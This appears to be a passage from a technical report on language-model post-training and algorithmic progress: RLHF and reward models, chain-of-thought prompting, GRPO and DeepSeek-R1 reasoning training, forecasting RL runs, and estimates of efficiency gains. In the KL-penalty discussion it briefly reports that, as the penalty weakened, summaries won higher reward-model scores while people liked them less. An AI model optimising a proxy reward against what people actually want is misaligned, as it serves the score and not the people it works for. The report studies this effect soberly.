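The methods discussed so far change how well a model predicts text or how fast it runs, while post-training changes how it behaves, which loss measures poorly. Learning from human feedback made even fairly small models much more useful, but small experiments were misleading about its side effects. Reasoning methods are harder to test on small models because a model has to solve some problems before it can learn from its successes.

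### How a model learns from comparisons

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that it earns more of some reward. Nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, so *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) estimates the reward from people's choices:

1. The model writes several answers to the same request, and people choose the one they prefer.
2. Researchers train a second network, the *reward model*, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices.
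3. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the first model to get higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour.

If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the probability that people prefer A is

P = 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If two responses have equal scores, a person has a 50% chance of preferring either one. If one response leads by one point, the chance that a person prefers it is 73%, and if it leads by two points, the chance is 88%. Training the reward model adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

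With the penalty included, the full reward for an answer is

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where π is the probability that the model now gives this answer, ρ is the probability that the original model would have given it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that training has made ten times as likely loses 2.3β points. The penalty is needed because the reward model is only reliable for answers similar to those people have compared. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, varied its strength for a model that wrote summaries. As they weakened the penalty, people at first liked the summaries more, then less. Eventually, higher scores from the reward model went with summaries that people liked less.

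### From simulated robots to GPT-3

Modern RLHF began with simulated robots and Atari games, not language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to control the robots and play the games using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. With 700 choices per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 choices, were more mixed, and in one game the program never got past the first level. One robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, from 900 choices, which took less than an hour to make.

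An Atari run took about a day on one Nvidia K80 chip and cost about $25, less than the $36 the human labour would have cost at the US minimum wage. Even at the chip's full speed, a run would have used less than 10¹⁸ FLOP, under a thousandth of what the ConvS2S ensemble for French translation used in the same year. These cheap runs also revealed a problem that would matter for language models. In some tests, a program that knew the true reward chose between clips in place of people. When it compared only clips from the start of training, the Pong player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score.

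*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. People chose the most positive or the most vividly descriptive of four continuations of a passage. After training on 5,000 choices, people preferred the trained model's text to the original's 88% of the time for positivity and 86% for descriptiveness. Training on 20,000 choices was not clearly better than training on 5,000. By the usual approximation, the reinforcement learning took about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, not counting pretraining. The method also worked on a 124-million-parameter model, with an automatic classifier replacing the human judges.

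Ziegler and colleagues' results for summarisation were less convincing. After training on 60,000 human choices, the model mostly copied whole sentences from the article. People preferred its summaries to the human-written ones but not to the article's first three sentences. The researchers suspected that some judges used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If so, a larger model would also have learned to copy.

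Stiennon and colleagues trained their judges more carefully and used larger models, so it is unclear how much each change helped. People preferred the summaries of their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model reached about 65%, even after a correction for its longer summaries.

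Reward models improved steadily with size. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, and each doubling in size raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 points. A researcher with only the smaller models could probably have predicted the accuracy of the larger ones, although accuracy can't exceed the rate at which people agree with one another.

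*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended RLHF from summaries to the requests that customers sent to GPT-3. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and to rank four to nine answers to each request, then used this data to train InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. People preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. The largest InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons without such examples and 71% with them.

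If the 1.3-billion-parameter model was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, its pretraining took about 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of GPT-3's. On this measure, RLHF was therefore worth more than a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, and a fairly small model was enough to show it. The comparison favors RLHF, because GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions. The small model's success also depended on a larger one, the 6-billion-parameter reward model used to train it.

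A researcher who measured only loss would have missed some of the improvement. When Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on the example answers, its loss on held-out answers began to worsen after one pass through the data, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving with further passes.

### Side effects that changed with size

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) applied RLHF to seven Anthropic models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. On standard tests of knowledge and language understanding, when the prompt contained no worked examples, RLHF lowered the small models' scores but raised those of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. With examples in the prompt, the two largest models did about as well as they had before RLHF.

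A laboratory with only small models might have concluded that RLHF makes a model more pleasant and less capable. Bai and colleagues warned that naive extrapolation from small models could lead to this kind of mistake. In their tests, RLHF also made large models more truthful, and the effect grew with size. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT was generally more truthful than GPT-3, but their 1.3-billion-parameter version was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

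The small models in Anthropic's experiment had some disadvantages besides their size. Almost all the answers that people had compared came from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models had seen little text like that of the small models, whose training was often unstable. Bai and colleagues also did not mix ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which reduced the damage to test scores for Ouyang and colleagues. A better recipe might have made the small models' results less misleading. Even with Anthropic's recipe, people preferred the post-RLHF answers of models more than fifty times smaller than the largest.

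Other evidence conflicts on whether RLHF helps large models more. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that simple methods for making models helpful and honest brought larger benefits in larger models. But in *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained models with about 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters and found that the larger ones gained less from RLHF when the reward model stayed the same size. Even the 9-billion-parameter model made modest gains. In one set-up, its average score on five benchmarks rose from 50.7 to 52.3.

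The reward models may explain part of the conflict. Hou and colleagues used reward models of 9 and 32 billion parameters, much smaller than their largest language model, and suggest that inaccurate rewards may be limiting progress. Yet Ouyang and colleagues got large gains for a 175-billion-parameter model with a 6-billion-parameter reward model. Ouyang and colleagues measured whether people liked the answers, while Hou and colleagues looked mainly at maths, science and programming, where a small reward model is probably less able to judge a large model's work. RLHF therefore has no single compute-equivalent gain that grows or shrinks with scale. Surveys based on pretraining loss leave out its benefits.

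Small models can still be useful for choosing training data. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) used a small model to select prompts for RLHF, and the same selection made a large model significantly better than the baseline.

### Chain-of-thought prompting failed in small models

In *chain-of-thought prompting*, a researcher puts a few worked solutions into the prompt, without changing the model, so that it writes out intermediate steps before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) found that this helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

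*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports that the method starts to help at about 10²³ FLOP of training compute. Google's largest PaLM model used only 25 times as much, about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so no model trained with a thousandth of PaLM's compute could have shown the benefit.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether GPT-3 models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. This related experiment gives an idea of what a researcher with small models would have seen.

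| Parameters | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 350 million | 1.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 1.1% |
| 6.7 billion | 8.7% |
| 175 billion | 38.5% |

The difference between the two smallest models is well within the margin of error, so a researcher with only those two would have had no trend to extrapolate.

The model size needed for chain-of-thought reasoning has fallen a lot since 2022, as developers have trained small models on more and better text. By 2024, even before RLHF, the 9-billion-parameter model that Hou and colleagues used scored 85% on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school maths problems. Small experiments on step-by-step reasoning that would have failed in 2022 can therefore work well with newer small models.

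### Why a model needs some successes to learn from

In maths and programming, a computer can often check whether an answer is right, so reinforcement learning needs no human judges or reward model. The model tries each problem several times and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A common algorithm, GRPO, then compares each attempt with the others on the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward)/standard deviation of the rewards

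Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model gets 13 of 64 attempts right. The average reward is 0.20 and the standard deviation is 0.40, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +2 and each wrong one about −0.5. If all 64 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from those attempts.

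A model that solves a problem with probability p on each attempt has a 1 − (1 − p)⁶⁴ chance of solving it at least once in 64 independent attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | Expected successes in 64 attempts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.8 | 99.9999% |
| 1% | 0.64 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.064 | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.0064 | 0.64% |

With a success rate of 20%, practically every problem provides a training signal. At 0.01%, only about 6 in 1,000 do, and those usually have just one correct attempt each, which may be a lucky guess. The model also needs 2,000 times as many attempts per success.

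Moderate differences in ability can produce such a gap. Suppose a model must get ten steps right to solve a problem. A model that gets each step right 85% of the time solves about 20% of such problems (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20), while one that does so 40% of the time solves only about 0.01%. Reinforcement learning would work well on the first model and appear useless on the second.

The weaker model would still solve 16% of two-step problems, so a researcher could train it on those. They could also train it to imitate worked solutions first. Before training, it takes little compute to measure a model's success rate on problems of different difficulty, and the results would show whether a small experiment has any chance of working. The smallest model size at which the method appears to work therefore depends on the choice of problems as well as on the model.

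### Direct training and learning from a larger model

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known public test of this kind of training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had its large pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base attempt each problem 16 times, and rewarded it for correct answers and for following a simple format, without first showing it human solutions. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek called the resulting model R1-Zero.

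The starting accuracy was already high enough for learning. A model that solves a problem 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. The training problems were not all as hard as AIME problems, so this is only a rough guide.

DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which reached 47.0% on the same competition. A model of the same size reached 72.6% by learning to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 instead, a method called *distillation*. Distillation produced the better small model, but it requires an existing strong large model, so its success is little evidence that researchers could have discovered reasoning training with small models. The 47.0% result is more relevant to that question, and it is a good result for a model that had no large model's solutions to copy. Direct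 reinforcement learning also worked on a 7-billion-parameter maths model.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes ProRL, a later project that trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, for 16,000 GPU-hours. At the H800 speed assumed earlier, this is at most about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, well below a thousandth of today's largest runs. The model improved significantly and rivalled larger ones on some benchmarks. But it started with reasoning distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the result is evidence that reinforcement learning can improve a small model, but not that a small model can learn to reason without help from a large one. Another group compared several algorithms on Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and found that a simple combination of techniques beat more complex methods.

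The 32-billion-parameter experiment is small only in parameter count, because its model took a lot of compute to pretrain. Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, or about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is at least as much as DeepSeek-V3 took.

### Cheap experiments on expensive models

Much post-training research uses little compute but starts from a large pretrained model, unlike the small experiments in earlier sections, which trained a model from scratch. The table compares the compute used in some post-training experiments with the compute used to pretrain their models.

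| Experiment | Its own compute (FLOP) | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought test on a 175-billion-parameter model | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 to 900,000 |
| Imitating example answers, largest InstructGPT | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 to 740 |
| RLHF, largest InstructGPT | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 3.1 × 10²³ | 1 to 61 |
| Reinforcement learning, R1-Zero | 9 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1 to 27 |

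The first row assumes 1,000 problems with 1,000 tokens each. This would cost about a dollar at the prices used earlier, or several dollars in practice, because generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently. The InstructGPT figures come from Ouyang and colleagues. The R1-Zero figures assume the same H800 speed as before and use 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining compute, both according to Khatri and colleagues.

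Chain-of-thought prompting therefore couldn't have been discovered with a small model of its day, but anyone with access to a large one could have tried it in an afternoon. Outsiders lacked the model, much as researchers without a large cluster can't test software for splitting training over many chips. A company that already has a frontier model can do many experiments of this kind without pretraining again, so a fixed stock of chips may limit its research less. Outsiders can do the same once a developer publishes a strong model's parameters.

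Reinforcement learning runs now use more compute. R1-Zero's training took about 17 times as much as the largest InstructGPT's RLHF, and Khatri and colleagues report a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. As these runs grow, trying every idea at full length becomes impractical, so it matters more whether a short run can predict the results of a long one.

### Forecasting a long run from its beginning

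Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study this question. They trained models on maths problems and measured the pass rate, the share of attempts that were right, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. A pass rate can't exceed 1, so instead of a power law they fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the run approaches. M is the compute at which half the improvement has happened, and B sets how steep the curve is.

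An invented example shows why the ceiling matters. Two methods both start at 0.35 and have a B of 1.7. The fast method has a ceiling of 0.52 and gets halfway from 0.35 to that ceiling in 1,500 GPU-hours. The slow method has a ceiling of 0.61 and takes 4,000 GPU-hours to get halfway to it.

| GPU-hours | Fast method | Slow method |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| 4,000 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| 8,000 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
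| 100,000 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

A researcher who stopped both runs at 4,000 GPU-hours and compared pass rates would choose the wrong method. The shapes of the curves are a better guide, because the fast method is already levelling off by then. Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in real runs. Runs with small batches of problems did better early on but fell behind later, and letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens slowed its early progress but raised its final pass rate.

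Their forecasts were accurate. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model and predicted a pass-rate ceiling of 0.645. When they continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, the pass rate levelled off near 0.65. If their Nvidia GB200 chips ran at a third of peak speed, the whole run took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours accurately predicted the pass rate up to 45,000 GPU-hours. Three repeated runs suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

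The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of curve. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same 50,000 GPU-hours, they got a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean the model eventually solves everything. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that ceiling to 0.74, while the S-shaped curve still gave 0.645.

These forecasts extend a run by a factor of only two or three, whereas Porian and colleagues predicted the best model size for a budget 23,000 times as large as their biggest runs. Khatri and colleagues also predicted the later part of a run from the earlier part of the same run, rather than a large model's results from a small model's. They leave scaling laws across model sizes and pretraining compute to future work.

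The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs used shorter runs to choose between methods. Most of the first comparisons took 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, or about 10²² FLOP, and the recipe built from the best methods remained stable at 100,000 GPU-hours. But the value of a single change depended on the rest of the recipe. Doing the last layer's calculations in 32-bit precision raised the performance ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in an early version. In the final recipe, it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped the larger mixture-of-experts model. A team that tested it only on the small model with the final recipe might have dropped it.

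Some runs also collapsed too early to be informative. The original baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, as more and more of its answers exceeded the length limit. Extrapolations were accurate for stable recipes, but a curve fitted to the stable part of a run can't predict a collapse.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds similar limits on such forecasts and reports that most runs end long before performance levels off. The S-shaped curve and a simpler law, in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles, both fitted the observed results almost perfectly. Their extrapolations were reliable up to about twice the compute in maths, but less so in programming and planning, where training was noisier.

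The slow method in the invented example shows why such forecasts can fail at larger amounts of compute. Between 2,000 and 8,000 GPU-hours, its pass rate rises by about 0.07 per doubling, so the simpler law fits perfectly. At 16,000 GPU-hours, this law predicts 0.62 and the true value is 0.59, a difference that noise could easily hide. At 100,000, it predicts 0.80, but the true value is 0.61. A researcher who sees only the early part of the run can't reliably tell which law is right.

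## How much of past progress came from gains that grow with scale?

Some studies estimate how much more efficient language models have become overall, then divide the gain among its causes. When efficiency is measured by pretraining loss, most of the gain in large models probably comes from switching from LSTMs to Transformers and from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's. Both changes save more compute as models grow. The size of the gain is very uncertain, and pretraining loss leaves out much of the benefit of better training data.

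### The 22,000-fold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* draws on test results for about 230 models, from a dataset that spans 2012 to 2023. It fits one formula to all of them:

L = A/(pN)^α + B/(qD)^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, as in the Chinchilla formula, and p and q measure how efficiently a model uses each. Both p and q grow exponentially with the model's publication date. Suppose p doubles every 24 months and q every 12. After 24 months, a developer can reach the same loss with half the parameters and a quarter of the tokens, which takes an eighth of the compute. The compute requirement has therefore halved three times in 24 months, or once every 8 months.

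The fit to real models gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending this trend from 2014 to 2023 produces the often-quoted 22,000-fold gain. The result is very sensitive to the halving time. Over ten years, a halving time of 8.4 months gives a gain of about 20,000-fold, while 4.5 months gives about 100-million-fold and 14.3 months gives about 340-fold. The paper calls the extrapolation naive, and nothing in its dataset directly shows even a 10,000-fold gain.

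The formula also assumes that efficiency depends only on the date. One version adds a term for the Transformer, but this term lowers the loss by a fixed 4.6%, so the Transformer's estimated gain only rises from 6.6 at 10²² FLOP to 7.2 at 10²⁵. If the true gain grows much faster than that, the rest appears in the formula as progress over time, as though researchers had kept finding new methods. Versions in which the exponents vary predicted losses almost as well, so we can't tell from these data which description is right.

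Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised another problem. Companies decide how much compute and data to use after they have seen how good their methods are, perhaps in small experiments. In a simplified version that considers only data, the true relationship is

ln L = constant − β ln D − γt − βε

where t is the date in years, γ is its effect, and ε is how far a company's methods are ahead of the average for that date. The rate of progress is γ/β. The dataset contains no measurements of ε. If companies with better methods use less data, because they can match their competitors without it, data looks less useful than it is. The estimate of β is then too low and the estimate of progress too high. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, the bias goes the other way. Whitfill simulated a world with true progress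 of 45% a year. A correlation of −0.5 between ε and ln D raised the estimate to 93%, and a correlation of +0.5 lowered it to 16.5%.

β is about 0.37 in experiments that hold methods fixed, but about 0.04 in the historical fit. Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that the fit overstates progress about ninefold. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the first author of the original estimate, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal."

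But the factor of nine is probably too high. Dividing the growth rate by nine would reduce a total gain of 22,000-fold to 3-fold, which is less than the 7.9-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured between LSTMs and Transformers in tiny runs. Part of the gap between 0.37 and 0.04 also arises because the historical formula leaves out irreducible loss. If 1.8 of a loss of 3 is irreducible, an exponent of 0.37 for the rest corresponds to about 0.15 for the total. The omission shrinks the estimated effect of the date in the same way, so it need not distort the rate of progress. Whitfill's general objection is still valid, and nobody knows the direction of the bias.

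### Tests at two model sizes

Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher chooses both the method and the compute. Sanderson and colleagues first classified seven methods using published evidence. They called a method compute-independent if it brings similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it brings a large gain at high compute but little or none at low compute. They classified the Transformer, mixture-of-experts, multi-query attention and sparse attention as compute-dependent, and FlashAttention, layer normalisation and rotary position encoding as compute-independent.

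In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. Rotary encoding represents token order by rotating each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so their match reflects the distance between them. Sanderson and colleagues added these methods, one at a time, to small GPT-2-style models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and trained every model for 50,000 steps.

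| Method | Classification | Gain estimated from papers | Measured gain, 50 million | Measured gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 4.8 to 7 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.67 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | Independent | 1.7 | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both of these plus FlashAttention | Independent | None given | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The results for the supposedly compute-independent methods don't fit that definition well. Their combined gain fell from 3.5 to 1.8 when the model roughly doubled in size. If that decline continued, the gain would disappear at about 220 million parameters. That is hard to believe, because developers of far larger models still use rotary encoding and some form of normalisation. Two sizes with one reported run each are too few to establish a trend. The runs were also short compared with the roughly 600,000 steps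 the larger model needs to converge, so the measured gains may partly reflect faster early learning.

The sparse-attention result for the larger model has the same inconsistency as the multi-query result described earlier. Sparse attention ended with a loss of 3.418, well below the baseline's 3.542. By the paper's definition, its gain therefore can't be below 1, but the reported gain is 0.964. Rotary encoding ended with almost the same loss, 3.398, and has a reported gain of 1.35.

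If the loss is correct, sparse attention went from clearly harmful to clearly helpful between the two sizes, which would make it more scale-dependent than Sanderson and colleagues concluded. A reversal that large from one doubling in size would be convincing only if repeated runs showed it. The reported gains for both compute-dependent methods in the larger model contradict the losses, so neither measurement is reliable. The experiment does show that both methods did worse than the baseline in the smaller model.

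### Why separate gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues tested more changes in an even smaller model. They took a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older one (*ablation*). With 20 tokens per parameter, each full run took about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or about six seconds on one H800 at the speed assumed earlier. They compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

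| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Below 1.05 |

None of these changes saves as much as a factor of two. Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing a method usually report larger gains for it than later comparisons do. Tuning can explain some of the difference. Stochastic gradient descent, an older and simpler optimiser, performed very badly with batches above 128 sequences. It came within a factor of 1.67 of AdamW only when they used a batch of 64 and settings from a recent paper.

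Researchers often multiply such gains to estimate total progress. For the step from the Retro Transformer, which has four older components, to the modern Transformer, multiplying them gives a gain of 3.55×, but Gundlach and colleagues measured only 1.33×. For the full step from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, multiplying gives 21.7×, but they measured 7.9×. They attribute the gap to the way the parts of a design suit one another. An old part does more damage in a modern Transformer than in a design whose other parts are equally old, so ablation exaggerates what each new part contributed.

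The results may depend on whether a test adds new parts to an old design, as Sanderson and colleagues did, or removes them from a new one. In their smaller model, the separate gains from layer normalisation and rotary encoding multiply to 3.43, close to the 3.48 they measured for the bundle. In the larger model, the product is 1.92 and the measured gain is 1.80. Small gains therefore don't always overlap as much as Gundlach and colleagues found, but a list of ablations is still a poor basis for estimating the total gain.

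### From 7.9 in small models to 3,360 in 2023

To estimate progress in large models, Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the compute of a leading model in 2023. They divided the total gain of 3,360 into three steps.

| Step | Gain | Doublings of efficiency | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a Transformer trained by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
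| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |

The last column gives what Gundlach and colleagues call shares of the *log gain*. Efficiency gains multiply, so shares of the total increase would depend on the order of the steps. If the Transformer comes first, it raises efficiency from 1 to 352, and Chinchilla's rule then raises it to about 1,300, an increase nearly three times as large. If Chinchilla's rule comes first, it adds only 2.7. Log gain can be counted in doublings, and the rule's 3.7-fold gain is 1.9 doublings in either order. The first two steps, whose gains grow with scale, account for 88% of the doublings.

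About a third of the progress was visible in runs that take seconds, including part of the 88%. At a loss that Transformers reach with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, even the Retro Transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM, or 2.6 doublings. Subtracting these from the 88% leaves 7.8 doublings that appeared only as compute grew, or about two thirds of the total.

The comparison with the 22,000-fold estimate also needs care, because "everything else" leaves out better data and better tokenisers. It consists mainly of the 1.33 from newer Transformer components and an assumed factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues use other papers' estimates of the missing gains, about 3 for data and about 1.6 for tokenisers, in their total for small models, which is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76. Including both gains at 2023 scale would raise the 3,360 to about 16,000 and lower the share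 of doublings that appeared only with scale to 56%.

Earlier versions of the paper gave different totals, which some commentary still quotes. The abstract for the 2026 ICML conference gives a 6,930-fold gain. Using an earlier version, Forethought reports a 21,400-fold gain by 2025, but only a 155-fold gain if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. By these figures, about half the doublings needed more compute, and with compute fixed, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of about every 7. Almost all of the 155-fold gain comes from replacing the LSTM.

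### How far the extrapolation goes

The largest Transformer in the experiments used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so its fitted line has to be extended by about five orders of magnitude to reach the 2023 compute budget. The LSTM's line has to be extended further, because the fits suggest an LSTM would need on the order of 10²⁵ FLOP to match a Transformer trained with that budget. That is over a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained.

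The lines extend so far that a small change in slope has a large effect on the total. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter gives totals from 485 to 35,860 if the curves still match the losses measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also changed the exponent without this constraint, which gave totals from 17 to 2.16 million. This second test is too pessimistic because it effectively rotates the line around a point at 1 FLOP, so the new line no longer passes through the measured losses.

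A change of a quarter is several times the statistical error in the fitted exponents, but better tuning of the LSTM might well produce a change that large. Gundlach and colleagues consider tuning a larger source of uncertainty than the fits. Their assumption about irreducible loss matters much less, because any value from 1.6 to 2.2 gives similar exponents.

The share of progress from scale-dependent methods varies much less than the total. If the gain from everything else stays at 2.6-fold, the first two steps account for 85% of the doublings when the total is 485-fold and 91% when it is 35,860-fold. Errors in the Chinchilla step also hardly affect the share, because Gundlach and colleagues calculate the Transformer's 352-fold gain by adjusting its line for Kaplan's inefficient division of compute. If Kaplan's rule needed only 2.2 times as much compute as Chinchilla's, as the corrected calculation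 suggested, the Transformer's gain would rise to about 590-fold and the total would not change.

Forethought argues that the scale-dependent share may be too low, because the gain from mixture-of-experts probably also grows with scale. Tian and colleagues' formula puts that gain at 7.2 at 10²² FLOP. Using this figure instead of the assumed factor of 2 would raise the total to about 12,000 and the scale-dependent share to 97%. The share could also be too high, if Gundlach and colleagues missed many useful changes that work at every scale. They tested only a few components, and their study stops in 2023.

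### How the same models can show fast progress or none

Gundlach and colleagues calculate that if developers stopped inventing new methods and trained the same mixture-of-experts Transformer with more compute each year, its gain over the LSTM would still grow by about 63% a year. Its gain over a dense Transformer would stay at their assumed factor of 2, so progress by that measure would be zero.

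The gain grows because the scaling lines for the Transformer and the LSTM have different slopes. As the Transformer's compute budget C increases, its gain over the LSTM grows roughly as C^0.39. If compute rises 3.5-fold a year, the gain rises each year by a factor of 3.5^0.39, or about 1.63. This growth comes from the added compute, without any improvement in the developers' software.

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses this argument to dismiss the 8-month halving time as mostly an artefact. Byrnes thinks changes to the core learning algorithm, apart from the switch to the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule, have added less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. This estimate combines a factor of up to 3 for mixture-of-experts, less than 1.5 for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and a guess of 2 for everything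 they left out.

One commenter on the essay objected that the historical dataset includes models with different amounts of compute at different dates. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the fit should show no progress. That is right in principle, but compute and publication date are strongly correlated in the data, so their effects are hard to separate. Another commenter listed many recent methods that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including the Muon optimiser, which the commenter credited with a gain of about 2x. A co-author replied that these methods came after the period the paper covers.

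How many discoveries past progress seems to have required depends on the choice of reference. Measured against the Transformer, the history contains one large discovery, a correction to the training rule and a few small improvements, whereas a gain of 63% a year sounds like a steady supply of new ideas that someone had to find and test. Once developers had switched to the Transformer, they needed larger runs mainly to get the gain from a discovery already made.

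This also makes past rates a poor guide to a future with fixed compute. Ho concludes in the Epoch AI essay that fast software progress may be hard without larger training runs. Forethought accepts that argument but adds that progress could be either slower or faster than past rates suggest. If each range of compute has its own set of useful methods, the methods found in smaller models are little evidence of how many remain to be found in today's models.

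### How much came from better data

All the totals above measure loss, which makes it hard to determine how much better training data contributed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* can't separate the effects of better methods and better text on how much a model learns from each token. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data or post-training. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another at 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, although the comparison's creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own dataset.

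Epoch AI's essay suggests that better data may explain most of the progress in training efficiency, but it concludes that data and scale-dependent methods both matter and that neither clearly accounts for the estimated gains. Ho's best guess for recent software progress is tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs don't seem different enough to explain that gap. Developers have also replaced raw web pages with filtered and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about, and they spend billions of dollars on data. A model that learns from a larger one can also take much less compute to train. DistilBERT kept 97% of the original BERT's performance with 3% of its training compute, but that figure leaves out the compute used to train BERT.

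Byrnes applies a similar argument to nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that this might consist of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from faster software and 8 from better data. Byrnes chose these guesses to match the total, so they show only that the explanation is possible. Byrnes also points out that better data should help much more on such tests than on the loss for a fixed text. Better data is therefore a weak explanation for the original 22,000, which is based on loss.

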